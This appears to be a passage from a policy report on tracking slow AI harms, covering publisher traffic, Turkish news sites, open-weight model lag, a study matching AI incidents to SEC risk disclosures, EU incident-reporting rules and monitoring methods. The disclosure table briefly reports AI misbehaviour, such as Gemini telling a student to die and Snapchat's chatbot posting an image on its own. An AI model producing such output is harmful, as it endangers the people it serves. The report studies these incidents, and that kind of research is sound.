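Publishers know their own traffic better than anyone, so their reports deserve weight. But they are negotiating with AI companies over payment for their content, which gives them a reason to stress their losses. Visits can also fall for other reasons, such as readers moving to social media or asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine.

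### The Turkish news sites

In November 2024, independent news outlets in Turkey reported that changes to Google's algorithms had cut their traffic by 60–80%. The outlets lost visitors from Google News and from Discover, a feed of articles that Google picks for each user. The case did not involve AI summaries. Allmendinger and colleagues use it as a leading example of an AI harm of a type that the company responsible had never disclosed to investors as a risk.

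The 60–80% figure seems to come from a social media post by Bahadır Özgür, a journalist at the news site Gazete Duvar, quoted in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey*. He gave no data or method. Later accounts give very different numbers:

- Nine outlets said in a joint statement that many sites had lost 98% of their referrals from Discover and Google News (Bianet's *Turkey's independent media protest Google over ‘algorithmic censorship'*).
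- The International Press Institute's *Letter to Google urging action on algorithmic impact on independent media* repeats the 60–80%, but applies it only to traffic from Google News and Discover.
- An opposition politician, Utku Çakırözer, told a parliamentary committee that some sites had lost 33% to 35% of their users and more than 40% of their page views, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish lawmakers slam Google over declining traffic to independent news sites*.

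The largest and smallest of these figures can both be right. If a site got 35% of its visitors from Discover and Google News and lost 98% of those, its total traffic would fall by about 34%. That would still be very serious for a small newsroom, but it is about half the loss Özgür described.

*Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025) reports that Google said it does not target individual sites and would "never manipulate search results" to promote or disadvantage a viewpoint. Google representatives later told the committee that the company had made nearly 5,000 changes to its search algorithms in 2024, none specific to one country, and that it does not aim to restore any site's earlier traffic. Google's lawyer accepted that changes can affect some publishers much more than others.

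The International Press Institute argues that Google's systems favour a few pro-government outlets and reward sites that copy other people's reporting. The accusation of political bias is unproven. The institute has asked Google for raw traffic data, which researchers could use to check whether pro-government sites lost visitors after the same updates and whether comparable sites in other countries did.

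Private companies in Turkey are reluctant to advertise with independent media, so these outlets rely heavily on money from Google. An algorithm can therefore do them serious damage even if it isn't biased. Gazete Duvar announced its closure in March 2025 and blamed both the lost revenue and inflation, but it is unclear whether it would have survived if it had faced only one of them.

It is also unclear how much of this to attribute to AI. Google's ranking systems use machine learning, but none of these accounts identifies what changed in the updates, and a simpler algorithm controlled by Google could have had the same effect. The harm depended at least as much on Google's role in directing Turkish readers to news as on the technology.

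### Open-weight models, prices and new entrants

Control over the models themselves looks much less secure. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model to score as high on a combined set of benchmarks and defined the lag as the time between the two.

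On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level that the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag has risen and fallen since 2024, with no clear sign that the closed developers are extending their lead.

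Other methods give longer lags. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

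A lag of even ten months would limit what the leading companies can charge, since customers could switch to a slightly older model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching the original ChatGPT's model on one benchmark fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024.

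Open-weight models have many more developers than closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial closed providers, but it also describes the use of open models as highly concentrated, so most of the new entrants have few users. Companies that download a free model still have to run it somewhere, and many rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to do so. Open weights therefore weaken the hold of OpenAI and Anthropic far more than that of the cloud companies.

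### When a market share becomes a harm

A company can win a large share of a market by selling something better or cheaper, which benefits its customers. It can also protect its share by keeping rivals away from customers. In August 2024, American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search this way, by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google's share of about 90% of searches was not itself illegal. In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

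Contracts and waiting times could show whether concentrated computing power is causing harm. A cloud company's share of computing power would harm outside laboratories, and eventually their customers, if the company charged those laboratories more than it charged its own or made them wait longer for new chips. In the market for models, prices that stayed high while costs fell and no competitor undercut them would suggest harm. So far, nearly the opposite has happened. If AI were moving income from workers to owners, labour's share of income should fall fastest in the industries that use AI most.

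A publisher can turn down a bad offer from an AI company for its articles, but one that gets a third of its visitors from Google can hardly leave Google's search results to keep its pages out of the AI summaries. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should have to let publishers opt out of the summaries while staying in search. Such a rule would also produce better evidence, because researchers could compare the traffic of sites that opted out with that of similar sites that did not.

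## Company filings and legal reporting duties

Incident databases mostly depend on journalists and volunteers to notice a harm. Companies know more about their own systems, and the law sometimes requires them to write down what could go wrong, so their documents might describe slow harms that the databases miss. In the United States, companies registered with the SEC must describe their important risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports, and they can face legal action if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these warnings match the harm that AI has done.

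### How the study compared incidents with filings

The study collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies with at least one AI incident. It extracted passages from them, each made up of a sentence that mentions AI and the sentences on either side. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked each passage for a harm that AI could cause or had caused. If it found one, it labelled the passage with one or more of the 24 MIT subdomains, the same labels it used for incidents. Of 7,495 passages in the Risk Factors sections, 2,367 named such a harm. The rest discussed AI only as a business matter, for example by warning about competition.

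For each of the 1,901 matched incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Warned before | Warned after | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini told a student to die; Alphabet had warned of "harmful content" |
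| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted an image by itself; Snap added a warning two months later |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems collected minors' data; its next report no longer had the privacy passage |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse |

A company could also get credit for disclosure afterwards if it reported the incident itself in a separate filing.

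A person labelled 100 of the passages without seeing the model's answers, and the person's labels closely matched the model's (a kappa of 0.89). Two language models then compared 94 of the covered incidents with the passages that supposedly covered them. Each classified the passage as describing the right kind of harm in 89 cases. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may share some errors.

The method favors companies because it counts even general statements as warnings. One sentence in Alphabet's January 2024 report lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, intellectual property infringement, privacy and cybersecurity among the possible risks of its AI. That sentence alone counts as a warning about six of the 24 subdomains. In the check of 94 incidents, almost half of the valid matches relied on general statements like this.

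### Which harms the filings left out

Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include false information, security flaws and unreliable performance. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, which is Allmendinger and colleagues' term for disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and power centralisation. Companies did not disclose the type of risk for 38 of the 40 incidents of power centralisation.

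Companies missed a smaller share of incidents involving the other economic harms. They missed between 55% and 64% for inequality and employment quality, and between 30% and 42% for the devaluation of human effort, which was among the best-disclosed risks.

These differences also appear within individual companies, so a few companies that disclose very little do not fully explain them. Alphabet had warned of the relevant type of risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, to estimate how often companies would have warned of each kind of harm if warnings had no connection with it. Companies would have warned beforehand of 29% of social system harms, but they actually warned of 1%.

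Disclosure has improved overall. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. But they still missed 96% of social system harms from 2024 onwards, compared with 99% before 2024.

The improvement seems to come from the attention AI received after ChatGPT appeared, rather than from companies learning from their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases where a company began to warn of a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

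Filings are even less useful as a record of past harm. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. After another 23 incidents, they changed a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

### Materiality and the right to sue

American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's shares. The law therefore requires a company to disclose harm to other people only if that harm might cost the company money.

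Suppose an AI company's product costs 20,000 translators $5,000 each in a year (invented figures). The translators lose $100 million in total, but competing with them is legal, so they have no claim against the company and its investors have little to worry about. If the company copied the translators' books to train the product, however, they might be able to sue for copyright infringement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that authors brought over pirated books.

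This probably explains why the devaluation of human effort looks so well disclosed. The study's coding rules count a warning about intellectual property infringement as disclosure of that risk. Many of the apparent warnings may therefore concern copyright claims against the company rather than lost income for people whose work AI replaces, such as illustrators whose clients switch to AI images.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue more generally that companies disclose a harm when someone can hold them liable for it. Victims of discrimination or privacy violations can often sue or complain to a regulator, but when power becomes more concentrated, the loss is spread across the public and usually nobody has a legal claim. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, and although the victims are usually identifiable, American law largely protects platforms from liability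 for what other people post, including deepfake advertisements.

Amazon had warned of the relevant type of AI risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. But an injury in one warehouse can be very serious for the worker and still be too small to affect the value of Amazon's shares. The lack of a warning is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law.

The argument about who can sue is plausible, but the study did not test it directly because it had no data on what the incidents cost. Some of the missed harms may have been expensive for the companies that failed to disclose them.

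The finding on power centralisation also needs care, because the study used only passages that mention AI. Alphabet's annual reports contain long warnings about competition cases, which would not count unless they mentioned AI nearby. The 38 missed incidents show that companies rarely describe concentrated power as a risk of AI, but investors may have read about the same problem elsewhere in the report. The result also depends on the use of 24 narrow categories. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the seven broad MIT domains instead, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%.

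Even perfect disclosure under these rules would leave most incidents out, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no company registered with the SEC.

### British annual reports

British companies must also describe their main risks each year. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. In 2025, 8.5% of reports mentioned workforce risks from AI and 2.9% mentioned environmental risks. These two figures are rough, because the model and a human reader often chose different sets of risk categories for the same passage.

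Most warnings contained little detail. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had mainly substantive passages on AI risk, meaning passages that explained how the harm might arise and gave concrete controls or targets. Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons, including that a specific warning could expose a company to lawsuits or worry investors.

The reports contained almost nothing about harm that had already occurred. The model found nine possible passages in seven reports. Jaworski and Sutton read them and concluded that only five described real incidents caused by AI. In 2025, 18 of the 20 reports from companies that run data infrastructure did not mention any AI risk, though these companies might be expected to discuss AI's demand for electricity. The sample is small, and some of these companies may discuss electricity without connecting it to AI.

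### Double materiality

The American test applies financial materiality, which concerns effects on the company. Impact materiality concerns the company's effects on people and the environment, even if those effects never cost the company money. Under double materiality, a company must report on both kinds of effects.

For the gas turbines in Southaven, for example, a report based on financial materiality might mention the NAACP's lawsuit and the possible fines. One based on impact materiality would also cover the estimated deaths from fine particles more than 150 km away, even though nobody can identify the victims and their families will never sue.

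The European Union's sustainability reporting standards apply double materiality. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but none specifically addresses AI. A company could still report a data centre's emissions under the climate change topic, or the effects of monitoring software under the topic covering its own workforce. But it would not have to say how much of either was due to AI, so a reader could not easily add up AI's effects across companies.

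Companies also decide for themselves which effects are material. Jan Nahrstedt's study of two years of European reports found that companies were less likely to consider harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. Double materiality may therefore reduce, but not remove, the bias against people who have no influence over the company. The EU has also limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which excludes most translation agencies and many businesses that rent computing power.

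Allmendinger and colleagues suggest another remedy. Public authorities could fine companies for harm to others, which would make that harm financially material. This could work for unlicensed pollution or unlawful surveillance, but it would not help with legal harms, such as a publisher paying translators less because software can do a first draft.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents. High-risk uses include recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, and controlling water, gas or electricity supplies. To count as serious, an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system must cause one of these outcomes, even if only indirectly:

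- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition covers harm to the environment, but few of the harms from data centres are likely to qualify. If a fault in an AI system that controls the pressure in a gas network released a large amount of methane, the provider would probably have to report it. A data centre that runs on electricity from polluting sources would probably not qualify, because no high-risk AI system has malfunctioned. The European definition does not mention the development or ordinary use of AI, whereas the OECD's does, which let the OECD's software include xAI's turbines.

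The duty covers some harm to workers. For example, if recruitment software unlawfully rejects older applicants, the breach of their rights could be a serious incident. The duty does not cover an employer advertising fewer junior jobs because AI does the work, since that is not a breach.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague. In September 2025 the European Commission invited comments on how to interpret them (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

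The reporting deadlines suit sudden events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists them as two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. It also notes that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and would then depend on reports from the people affected. A provider of scheduling software, for example, may never learn that its product has made thousands of people's working hours less predictable.

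Most reports will go to the national authority that supervises products on the market. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sends some to the European Commission's AI Office instead. These are mainly about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office must pass the information on to the national authority, but neither has to publish it. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports that reach different parts of the EU, so researchers may not be able to look for patterns in them.

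The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should start on those dates too. Systems put on the market before then will generally fall under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them. A recruitment tool first sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside the duty for years.

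Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not suspend the rules for general-purpose models.

American states require less reporting. In California and New York, developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Nothing that Sidhu and colleagues list in the definition would cover lower pay, higher electricity bills or ordinary pollution.

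### Energy reports from model developers and data centres

Two other European rules require companies to record AI's energy use even when nothing has gone wrong. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy use. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

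Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice document the electricity used to train a model, but for everyday use they document only a benchmark of the computation involved. These figures are not enough to calculate how much electricity a popular chatbot uses in a year, which also depends on the number and length of the requests.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on their electricity and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The EU publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. These reports should make estimates of data centres' total electricity use more reliable, but they do not separate AI from other computing.

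If operators also had to report the electricity used by AI chips, researchers would no longer need to guess AI's share. The extra cost would probably be modest, because many operators already measure the power going to groups of machines. Publishing the figures for each site would help identify where the local grid or water supply is under strain, although companies may object that competitors could learn from them.

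### Why companies avoid written records of harm

McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why companies have contributed so little to it. A person who sues for damages usually has to show harm, and their lawyers can demand the company's internal documents through discovery. A careful account of how a product hurt people could help engineers fix the product, but it could also become the best evidence against the company.

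Internal research on harms has become a greater legal risk for companies. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Such research can also expose a company to criticism outside court, as when Senate staff used Amazon's own study of work speed and injuries against it. Employers have a similar reason not to report automation on New York's layoff form, and none had ticked its automation box by early 2026.

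McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could prevent some repeated failures, but it would give outsiders no new information, and slow harms are often visible only when someone combines records from many companies. This approach could also make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

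United States aviation law offers a partial solution by barring official investigators' conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, while allowing their factual findings. A similar rule for AI could make companies more willing to cooperate with investigators while keeping the facts available to victims.

Responsible companies might also benefit from better public data. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Basu quotes McGregor's argument that people trust flying because governments collect accident data and know how safe it is per mile. Without such statistics for AI, he says, people will blame responsible companies for the harm that the worst ones do.

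Public disclosure can also change how companies behave. In 2017 Hans Christensen and colleagues studied a rule that made American mine owners include their safety records in financial reports. Injuries at these owners' mines fell by about 13% relative to mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, even though the records were already public elsewhere. Productivity fell by about 1%. However, mines already had a standard way to count injuries, and no equivalent exists for most of the slow harms from AI.

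McGregor recommends that governments begin by collecting reports of AI security incidents, because governments have long shared information about software flaws and companies are less likely to resist. This is politically sensible, but it would initially worsen the imbalance in the records. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and start with voluntary reporting.

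### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework, SORT, for getting more from existing data. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe*. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure in each of two periods.

An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Suppose software monitors the pace of 100,000 warehouse workers, and 6,000 of them have an injury that needs more than first aid in a year. Later, it monitors 150,000 workers, and 7,500 have such an injury in a year. The number of injured workers has risen by 25%, but the rate has fallen from 6 to 5 per 100 workers. In the framework, this trend is "mitigating" because exposure has grown while harm per person has fallen. If the rate had also risen, the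 trend would be "escalating". When exposure shrinks, a rising rate is "concentrating" and a falling rate is "receding".

The framework also ranks direct measurement from an authoritative source as the best evidence, followed by a combination of partial sources and then by experts' judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an answer. This avoids treating missing data as a sign that there is no harm.

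It cannot make up for poor records, as Mengesha and colleagues' own test on chatbots and self-harm shows. They found two matching cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 matching records, representing about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Almost all of these conversations must come from composite records, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase therefore depends on what one company chose to publish.

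The framework also does not solve the problem of attribution. In the warehouse example, the injury rate fell from 6 to 5 where software monitored workers. The software might still be causing injuries if the rate fell from 6 to 4 in otherwise similar warehouses without monitoring. An analyst would need data from the warehouses without monitoring to find out.

SORT needs fewer resources than the other proposals because a small team can apply it to public information. It would work best for harms that are already counted, such as workplace injuries, and would do little about those nobody records, such as translators' falling rates.

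### Surveys and administrative statistics

Surveys can reach people who appear in no company's records, including freelancers and people who have given up looking for work. They can also measure stress, the pace of work and how closely employers monitor people. The answers are more useful if the survey doesn't ask people to judge AI's role. For example, a translator knows what she earned per word last month, but she may not know why her client cut the rate. Researchers could ask translators for their rates every year and compare those who work in languages that machines translate well with those who work in languages that machines translate badly.

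Jaworski and Sutton describe surveys as expensive and prone to biased responses. The cost depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If the share of workers who lose a job to AI rose from 3% to 4%, a survey would need about 5,300 people in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At an assumed $40 per response, the survey would cost about $210,000 a year. Detecting the same change among workers aged 22 to 25 would take as many respondents from that age group alone, and they are harder to find.

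Administrative statistics come from records that governments or companies already keep, such as payrolls, tax returns and injury reports. They cover far more people than a survey and can reveal small changes in hiring. Their main weakness is that they rarely show which employers use AI or what they use it for. Governments could add a few questions about AI to existing business surveys and link the answers to employment records, as researchers have done in France and Denmark.

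This would cost the government relatively little, but it would also take up employers' time. If a million employers each spent five minutes on a new question, the total would be about 83,000 hours. Linking records also requires strict privacy protection, and the results often arrive a year or more after the event. This approach is probably the best for hiring and pay, where small effects on each employer can add up to a large one.

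### Monitoring modelled on public health

Many health authorities track influenza through a fixed group of clinics rather than news reports of individual cases. Each week, the clinics report how many patients they saw and how many had symptoms. The group covers only a small part of the population, but a rise in its numbers is informative because the clinics and the definition of a case stay the same.

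A similar panel could follow translators, illustrators or small publishers. Each member would report the same few facts every month, such as orders, prices and visits from search engines. Paying 200 members $1,000 each would cost a government $200,000 a year, and staff would probably cost more. The panel could detect a sharp fall in prices within months, which annual surveys and tax records cannot do. Researchers would still need a comparison group to tell whether AI was responsible. They would also have to replace members who went out of business and record why they left.

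Incident databases could also be used for slow harms in the way drug regulators use reports of suspected side effects. Those reports cannot prove that a drug caused a side effect, but regulators use unusual clusters of them to decide what to study more carefully. Similarly, several complaints about one company's scheduling software would not show how common the problem was, but they could prompt a survey of everyone whose employer uses it.

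Environmental monitoring could be more direct. An official air monitor near a large data centre would measure what residents breathe, and a second one farther away would help separate the site's emissions from the effects of weather or traffic. Equipment and staff for each site would cost far more than a survey question, so governments might reserve monitors for data centres that generate their own power. The monitors would have to be running before the generators arrive to provide a baseline. In Southaven, it is too late to measure ground-level air for July 2025, the month before xAI's first turbines were delivered.
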